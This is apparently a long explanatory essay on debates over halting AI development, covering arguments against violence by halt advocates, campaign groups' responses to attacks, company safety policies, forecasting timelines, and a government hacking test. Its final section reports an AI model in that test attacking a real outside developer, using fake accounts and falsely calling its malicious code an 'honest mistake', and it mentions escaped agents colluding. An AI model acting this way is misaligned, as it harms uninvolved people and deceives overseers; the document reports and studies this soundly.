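Some public calls for attacks come from people who want AI developed as fast as possible, often called accelerationists. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky collects posts in which a few of them taunt people who fear extinction over their nonviolence. He thinks they do this because an attack would help their side politically. He also notes that other accelerationists objected, and doesn't blame the whole movement.

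### The argument that believers should attack

More serious critics also argue that the fear of extinction leads to violence. City Journal wrote of Kirchner that the ideas of Stop AI and the fringes of the anti-AI movement could give a disaffected young man's violent fantasies "a moral rationale". As an argument about what a believer ought to do, it needs four premises:

1. Superintelligence will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
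2. Attacking a company, a datacenter or an executive would make that less likely.
3. Preventing everyone's death matters more than the harm the attack would do and the laws it would break.
4. No peaceful method would work as well.

Some critics say that advocates of a halt can't really believe AI could cause extinction, since they don't attack anyone. Others say the belief is too dangerous to spread. Yudkowsky mocks a third argument, that superintelligence cannot be dangerous because somebody might use the danger to justify violence. Whether an AI system could kill everyone depends on the system, not on how people react to the idea.

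The argument is powerful because the stakes are high. With about eight billion people alive, an attack that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. So a critic can admit that an attack would almost certainly fail and still claim that a believer ought to try.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejects the second premise because he thinks the AI industry can replace almost any part it loses. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down, Google would dismiss and replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. If a company were ruined, other buyers would take the chips it no longer needed, and Nvidia would still sell every chip it could make. If a researcher died just before making an important discovery, someone else would make it a few months later.

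In that last example, Yudkowsky concedes that the loss of one person might cause a short delay, but he thinks a delay is worth almost nothing without a worldwide ban. People who are more hopeful about alignment research should value a few extra months more, so to convince them, he also has to show that attacks do harm.

He argues that violence turns the public and politicians against a movement and that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Advocates of a halt need those politicians' support to get a treaty. Attacks could also give governments an excuse to crack down on protest and treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder.

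This harm can outweigh the lives an attack might save. Suppose an attack would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million through delay, but lower the chance of a treaty that saved everyone by one in a thousand. On average, it would save 8,000 lives and lose eight million. Someone who is surer of extinction should give more weight to both the benefit and the harm, so greater certainty does not make the attack a better idea. Yudkowsky compares such an attack to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which will not work however sure the parents are of the diagnosis.

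One reader objected in the comments that this comparison would not persuade a likely attacker, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman obviously has something to do with AI. The reader suggested comparing the attacker with someone who kills smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from returning. This comparison captures the mistake better, because smoking does cause cancer but killing smokers still wouldn't protect her.

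Another reader thought an attacker might want to frighten other executives. Replacing one executive would not defeat that aim, so Yudkowsky's examples don't fully answer this objection. But the fear would have to stop thousands of people in several countries, including some whose governments could give them armed protection. It would also have to last, because companies could resume the work as soon as people felt safe.

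### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky wants states to be ready to bomb a datacenter that defies a ban. He says this differs from an unlawful attack because people can predict and avoid lawful force. People who pay their taxes, for example, know that nobody will imprison them for tax evasion. Even if a law is unjust, people can learn what it requires. Under the ban he wants, Altman would have nothing to fear from the authorities as long as he didn't try to build a superintelligence.

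But predictability isn't enough to justify force. A gang could publish a list of forbidden research and attack only the people who ignored it, and its violence would be predictable and avoidable too. Yudkowsky's other condition, that lawful force comes from a small number of known authorities, is more important. If every group with a cause enforced its own rules, nobody could keep track of them all, and some would contradict each other.

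A commenter accepted the case against vigilantes but questioned whether the state always upholds the law. In the 1640s, the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws that he was breaking. The commenter argued that modern governments can also be arbitrary, and that people with no other way to protect themselves may be justified in using force.

This is a fair objection to obeying every government, but it doesn't justify attacking an American datacenter. Opponents of datacenters have won many local votes, and some members of Congress support them. Those members' bills may fail, but the opponents would still have had a vote.

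### If an attack would work

Yudkowsky deliberately leaves morality aside for most of his reply. He says some people would not be convinced by hearing that those who fear extinction have morals, and that one answer works for everybody: "It would not work." This is probably the best answer for someone who is close to violence and has decided that ordinary morality no longer applies.

Yudkowsky clearly thinks that unlawful attacks are wrong, but he doesn't say whether an attack would still be wrong if it could save everybody. Someone who accepted his reasoning but disagreed about the facts might conclude that an attack was justified, for example if they thought one company was so far ahead that stopping it would gain several years.

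Other advocates reject attacks without discussing whether they would work. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* calls violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) calls the attack "utterly indefensible". Both statements reject violence on moral grounds, but neither explains why this moral rule should hold when so many lives may be at stake.

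The best reason to reject attacks is that people make mistakes. Attackers have to be right about all four premises, and nobody checks their reasoning before they act. If they were 80% sure of each premise and the premises were independent, they should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. Someone desperate enough to consider violence is also unlikely to judge the alternatives well. Courts and parliaments make mistakes too, but they have to hear other people first, and a later court or parliament can often reverse the decision.

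A rule that allowed attacks on datacenters would also have to allow attacks by people who oppose a halt. Suppose someone believed that advanced AI would soon cure most diseases, so a halt would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. The rule would allow that person to attack PauseAI's offices. Few people who fear extinction would accept that. They could not object just by saying that they were right about AI, because the attacker would say the same.

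This argument does not prove that breaking the law is always wrong. Most people think a passer-by may break down a door to rescue someone from a fire, and the legal defense of necessity, which some Stop AI members wanted to use in court, is based on the same idea. In the fire, the danger is obvious and breaking down the door clearly helps. An attack on a datacenter meets neither condition, because experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be fatal, and destroying a datacenter would not clearly prevent it. If an attack ever met both conditions, this argument would no longer rule it out, so anyone who wants to reject violence in every case needs a stricter moral rule.

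### Whether damaging property is violence

Some activists say that breaking a machine is not violence because machines can't suffer. They have a point, since hurting a person is far worse than damaging a thing, and a separate word for hurting people is useful. PauseAI and Stop AI nevertheless both count property damage as violence. The definition matters more for Stop AI, because its members are willing to break the law.

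One reason to count property destruction as violence is that much of the public does. People who think of arson as violence won't trust a movement that argues its own arson is not. The environmental movement is overwhelmingly peaceful, but a small number of activists set fires or sabotaged logging, and the word "ecoterrorism" has made environmentalists in general seem more extreme than they are.

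Damaging property can also injure people. A fire in a building thought to be empty can kill a guard inside or a firefighter who responds. The law often allows people to use reasonable force to defend property, so an attempt to break equipment may turn into a fight.

Not every illegal act against property is violent. Few people would call graffiti violence, and a protester who sits in front of a gate damages nothing. But most people would call the ransacking of the AI laboratory violent, even if the intruders hurt nobody.

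### How the campaign groups responded

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, condemned the attack on Altman's home the same day and urged the police to hold whoever was responsible to account. PauseAI also condemned it, and said Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation and had not attended its events.

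PauseAI argues that frightened people need a peaceful way to act, and that without organised movements there would be more isolated individuals with nobody to restrain them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman much the same. The idea is reasonable, but these cases give it little support. Kirchner had spent more than a year organising peaceful protests before he reportedly gave up on them, and Moreno-Gama had found both groups online.

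Stop AI was better placed to act in Kirchner's case because its members knew him well. They refused him money, told the police and warned the companies he might threaten. City Journal, which is very critical of the group, credits it with alerting the police. The group was less careful in its public statement. It told Kirchner that he had not "yet crossed a line" he could not come back from, and ended by promising that it would win. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found that ending inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that Kirchner might attack them.

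In its own statement, PauseAI US stressed that it had little to do with Stop AI. It had organised a protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before he co-founded Stop AI, but had never worked with the new group. PauseAI US volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent, and organisers turn away protest signs with images, such as blood, that someone could mistake for a threat.

### Police and company attention to lawful critics

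These incidents have also drawn more attention from police and company security staff to people who have broken no law. PauseAI US already consults the authorities and site security staff when it plans protests. When Kirchner disappeared, OpenAI sent its employees three pictures of him and told them he had visited its offices before. It described him as "from StopAI", although he had announced hours earlier that he had left. Employees had good reason to want the warning, but it also linked the threat to the group that had reported him.

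After the attack on Altman's home, a PauseAI moderator began deleting Moreno-Gama's messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone. Colleagues stopped the moderator because the police might need the messages. Investigators who read them may also read replies from people who had only discussed AI policy with him.

Such messages are hard to interpret. In December 2025, Moreno-Gama wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message looks sinister now, but a volunteer could have written the same words to urge people to attend a demonstration.

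Anyone who searches for future attackers in this way will mostly find innocent people. Suppose one member in 10,000 is planning violence. A system that detects 90% of such people and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 110 innocent people for every real suspect. If the police questioned everyone flagged, some innocent people would probably stop taking part in lawful protest.

Strict moderation can also make a dangerous person harder to notice. Several months before the attack, Moreno-Gama introduced himself on Stop AI's public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says it firmly answered yes and that he never posted there again.

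## What mainstream safety research does instead

Most AI safety researchers work for companies, universities, nonprofits or government institutes. Some are as worried as the people who protest outside their offices. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Scher and colleagues think a risk that large justifies a halt, so people can agree about the danger but disagree about whether to stop.

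### The case for continuing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any serious way. He compares trying to learn about dangerous AI from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study how those faults arise and try to correct them.

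This explains why researchers needed better models than GPT-4, but not why they need better ones than they have now. Amodei calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which suggests researchers could study them for years. MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models running, so much of that work could continue during a halt. Supporters of further development can answer that stronger models may fail in new ways, which nobody can study in advance. Advocates of a halt agree, and fear that nobody would survive the first such failure.

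A second argument is about who builds the most advanced AI. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this could improve the whole industry through a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

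The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. That is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. Suppose Anthropic's influence lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, but the extra competition brings superintelligence a year sooner. The overall risk then falls only if that year of research would have lowered it by less than five points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, so on his own view losing a year could leave it much higher. He could answer that any time the field lost because of Anthropic was lost earlier, when researchers had less to learn from the models.

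The third argument is that AI's benefits are large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, and advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total, then a one-year halt would lead to 20 million preventable deaths. Even counting only people alive today, that halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A 30-year halt would lead to 600 million preventable deaths and would have to lower the risk by more than 7.5 points.

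The benefits are therefore a weak argument against a short delay but a serious one against a decades-long halt, which MIRI's might be. The real loss would be smaller than in this example, because MIRI's draft would let people keep using AI to discover drugs. Amodei also warns that authoritarian states would build AI first if democracies stopped. His warning counts against an American halt more than against MIRI's treaty, which China would have to sign.

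### Alignment training and interpretability

In alignment training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to behave as they want. People or other AI systems compare the model's answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic also uses a written "constitution", which sets out the values and conduct it wants from Claude. The goals Anthropic (2026) listed when it announced version 3.0 of its safety policy include systematic measures to ensure that Claude follows the constitution.

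Alignment training depends on working datacenters, because a developer who finds a fault in a model needs chips to retrain it. The datacenters must also be secure, since a thief who copied the model's weights could remove its good behaviour with further training.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from the numbers inside it. One method is to look for patterns of internal activity that accompany a recognizable idea, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The successful teams also learned a good deal from the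 training data, so the result doesn't show that interpretability alone would have been enough.

Interpretability research needs a model's files and enough chips to run the model, but far fewer chips than training a new one takes. A halt that left existing models available would disrupt this research less than any other technical safety work.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could escape its developers' control. The results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing a test of knowledge does not prove that a model would help someone produce a weapon. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and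 developers have more powerful models by the time such a trial ends.

A test makes datacenters safer only if someone can act on the result, by stopping a training run or keeping a model from users. Evaluators also need to see what happens inside the company, since a dangerous model can do harm before its release. Amodei therefore wants every frontier company to let in outside evaluators, such as the AI-testing nonprofit METR, to examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. At Anthropic, these evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

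Amodei proposes on-site evaluators who would check whether a company kept its own safety commitments and report what they found. The inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty would also work on site, but they would enforce a fixed limit on training.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding which precautions a more capable model requires. Anthropic released the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Under its "if-then" commitments, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

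In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for some of its models. These include programs that scan users' requests and the models' answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found this practical and reasonably cheap.

The programs offer no protection if someone steals the model and runs it on other chips, so the frameworks assume that datacenters are well guarded. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable hackers. RAND judged the standard "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

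### Regulation and control of chips

Laws can make voluntary precautions mandatory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that American law go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, placing outside evaluators inside companies, and limiting how fast companies may let AI improve itself.

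Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking, limiting or monitoring its chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills in Congress that deal with chips or the equipment for making them. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. It is meant to catch smugglers, so lawful buyers could keep their datacenters running.

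More ambitious schemes would let officials monitor large training runs or order a datacenter to shut down in an emergency. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch proposal uses largely the same tools.

### How this work differs from a halt

The table describes typical positions. Many people hold some mixture of the two.

| | Mainstream safety research | A treaty halt |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make each new generation of AI safe enough to build and use | Stop more capable AI until experts agree that superintelligence would be safe |
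| Time horizon | Months to a few years, set by the next models | Possibly decades |
| Main evidence | Experiments on existing models | Faults in existing models, and arguments about systems nobody has built |
| Institutions | Companies, outside evaluators and national regulators | An international body with inspectors, and states ready to use force |
| Funding | Company revenue and investment, with grants from governments and foundations | Mostly donations to small nonprofits |

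The two sides have very unequal resources. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If it spent 1% of that on safety research, it would spend more than $800 million. At the end of 2024, MIRI had about two years of reserves.

AI companies give their safety researchers chips, engineers and access to unreleased models, but they lose income if those researchers conclude that a model is too dangerous to sell. The researchers may be sincere, but the managers who decide what to do with their findings have a strong reason to want a model judged safe. This is one argument for evaluators whom the company does not pay and cannot fire.

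### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI now opposes building smarter-than-human AI, but its founders set it up in 2000 to bring such AI about as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Yudkowsky came to see this as a mistake, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. In January 2024, MIRI explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* why it was now putting policy and public communication ahead of research (MIRI, 2024).

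By December 2020, Soares had written that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky spent the next two years looking for a more promising plan. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proved more impressive than some of their colleagues had expected, which suggested less time was left. The public and politicians also took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader asked participants at a Senate forum to estimate the chance of doom.

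MIRI considered its new strategy, policy work, "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan was even less likely to work. Its first choice was a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. If governments would not agree to that, it wanted them to build an "off switch" of the kind Barnett and Scher later described. In its end-of-year update, MIRI wrote that without an international effort to suspend frontier research, an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely". It still supported some alignment research.

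Some MIRI staff disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart argued in a footnote to the January update that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, especially technical work that would help regulators write safety standards. Thiergart expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading decision makers at AI companies than by hoping for regulation.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. According to the update, both think that humans should not try to align superintelligence at their present level of intelligence. They want researchers to use a halt to find ways to make people smarter, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people.

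One reader of the update thought this pessimism was premature because, by their estimate, only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to the problem, many of them from similar assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades searching for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, until Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search. The possibility of a similar breakthrough is a good reason not to call alignment impossible, but it is hard to rely on one when its timing is unpredictable and companies expect superintelligence within a few years.

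Someone who replied on MIRI's behalf admitted that they would be much less eager for government intervention if they didn't believe alignment research will be too slow. Many mainstream researchers reject that belief, or think it is too uncertain to justify stopping AI development.

### Researchers who support limits

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter, including those of Bengio, Hinton and Russell, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

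Those researchers could sign the statement and continue their work without contradicting themselves. It would ban only superintelligence, without mentioning datacenters or limiting computation, and successful safety research would eventually lift the ban. Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yudkowsky would say that demand can't be met any time soon, so in practice he and Russell may want the same thing for the next several years.

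In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter with a narrower request, asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report by the think tank IFP. They wrote that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would create serious risks. IFP recommends that American officials use their talks with China to prepare ways to verify limits. The employees' request is similar to MIRI's 2024 fallback, since both would give governments the option of slowing AI down without requiring them to use it yet.

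The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at first imagined international coordination coming before serious American regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group argues that it may be better to start with American regulation. Slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, the US would lose less ground to China than opponents of a national slowdown fear.

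Signatures do not show what share of researchers agree, because they don't count those who disagree. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite is better evidence. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. About 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

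Most of these respondents did not specialize in safety, and a respondent could want slower progress without wanting governments to enforce a pause. They also answered three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Still, the survey suggests that in 2023 AI researchers agreed much more on supporting safety research than on slowing AI progress.

### Laboratory leaders and the antitrust suit

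Amodei's September essay changed the debate because he had previously thought a slowdown made little sense. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build better AI. The second was that the agents that escaped at OpenAI had worked together with what he called fanatical devotion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

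He proposed three steps: outside evaluators at every frontier company, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

According to Constantin, Sam Altman agreed within about a day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Trent reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Three and a half years after the 2023 pause letter asked the leading companies for a joint slowdown, their leaders said they wanted something similar.

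Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to arrange a joint slowdown. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a slowdown might count as such an agreement. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk may deter companies even from joint safety tests that would clearly benefit the public. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. Constantin notes that European companies could not get the same permission, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

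Researchers had foreseen the problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the research centre GovAI, describes four ways for developers to pause after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- The developers agree in advance to pause together.
- They share one auditor, and all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause.

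Agreements between companies carry the greatest antitrust risk. A legal requirement largely avoids this risk because obeying a law is not conspiring with other companies.

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements of opinion are weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a signed contract, but a company's lawyers may still advise it to say less.

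The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei was more positive, pointing out that the accord encouraged steps similar to his outside evaluators.

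Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leader that proposes a speed limit may be acting responsibly or protecting its lead, and outsiders can't easily tell which. They can judge the proposal by whether it would restrict the leader as much as its rivals and whether someone else would enforce it.

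### The dispute over Anthropic

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic removed this promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost quotes the company as saying it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when its models outpaced its safety measures.

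Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Federal politicians had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models, such as protection against the best government hackers. Anthropic says it could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

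The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company decided to keep developing AI and argue for rules. Yudkowsky also sees little use in a partial halt, but he concludes that governments must stop everybody.

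Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally while competitors kept going, which is when such a promise matters most. The decision also weakens the argument for a race to the top, because rivals that copy Anthropic's good practices may also copy its reasons for abandoning a burdensome one.

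The criticism became much louder when Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The organisers accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage, of dropping its commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

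According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement. The signatures therefore show wide distrust of Anthropic, but not support for shutting down datacenters.

Anthropic openly acknowledges the tension behind the first charge. It told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that the company's safeguards might fail. The second charge is accurate about the promise to pause. But "quietly" is a poor description of how Anthropic weakened its pledges in February, since the company announced the change publicly and gave its reasons. Amodei can answer the third charge by pointing to the laws he now proposes, and he says states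 should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. His current position doesn't establish what Anthropic's lobbyists did about earlier bills.

At the stock exchange on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and would stay under human control. This sounds much like the promise the company dropped in February, but he didn't specify which test result would require a delay. NPR also describes a weakness in Anthropic's governance. An independent trust appoints four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders, who each hold shares worth more than $20 billion, could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them.

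Amodei still thinks a halt is neither possible nor desirable, because he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

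## Whether AI can be made safe while development continues

Amodei and MIRI agree that companies should stop if they cannot build AI safely, but they disagree about whether companies can. Much of the disagreement is about whether methods for aligning and monitoring AI will be reliable before anyone builds a system that could disempower humanity, meaning that people could no longer control it or switch it off.

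The answer depends on when researchers will learn to align AI and when developers will build a dangerous system. Someone who thinks alignment is going well may still want a halt because they expect a dangerous system within two years, while someone who thinks alignment research has barely begun may oppose a halt because they expect no such system before 2050. Further development affects both dates, since it gives researchers better models to study but less time to study them.

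Calling a model reliable also requires a standard for how rarely it must fail. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 long tasks, most customers would never notice, but a company that ran a million such tasks a day would have 100 failures a day. If the system were able to take over, one failure might be enough for it to do so.

### How soon dangerous systems could arrive

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, horizons would reach a month of human work by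 about September 2027 and a year about 12 months later.

These dates are not very sensitive to measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At METR's doubling rate, an error of that size shifts the dates by only about four months.

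A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap alone would delay the forecast milestones by about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, and slower growth could delay the later milestones by many years.

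The AI Futures Project nevertheless shortened its forecasts sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

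Their main evidence is a study in which METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The study is hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret that evidence. Lifland and colleagues used several forecasting methods that gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but some start from METR's estimate and so cannot confirm it.

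Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust these. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and people with excellent records in political forecasting had all expected less progress than occurred.

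Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, debated the question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Giving equal weight to Erdil and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such AI before 2029 at 35% or more.

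To a supporter of a halt, this means that alignment methods may have to be ready in a year or two, and nobody should count on that. A supporter of continued work can answer that if Erdil is right, a halt now would give up more than a decade of benefits to avoid a danger that is still distant. Planning should give more weight to the early dates, because even Erdil's 20% is too high to ignore. But those dates do not settle whether to halt, because a forecast of AI's abilities does not measure how hard those abilities are to control.

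### An attack during a government test

Some of the best evidence about control comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well AI agents could hack. Each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connected and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

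In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and turned to a real developer's public software project, which it thought the target might use. The developer had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. The developer never approved the change, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

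Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the developer was part of the simulation, which might excuse the attack if the model believed it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real outsider, and let the model continue from there. They separately asked it whether the attack would be harmful and outside its task.

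With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm real people. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people.

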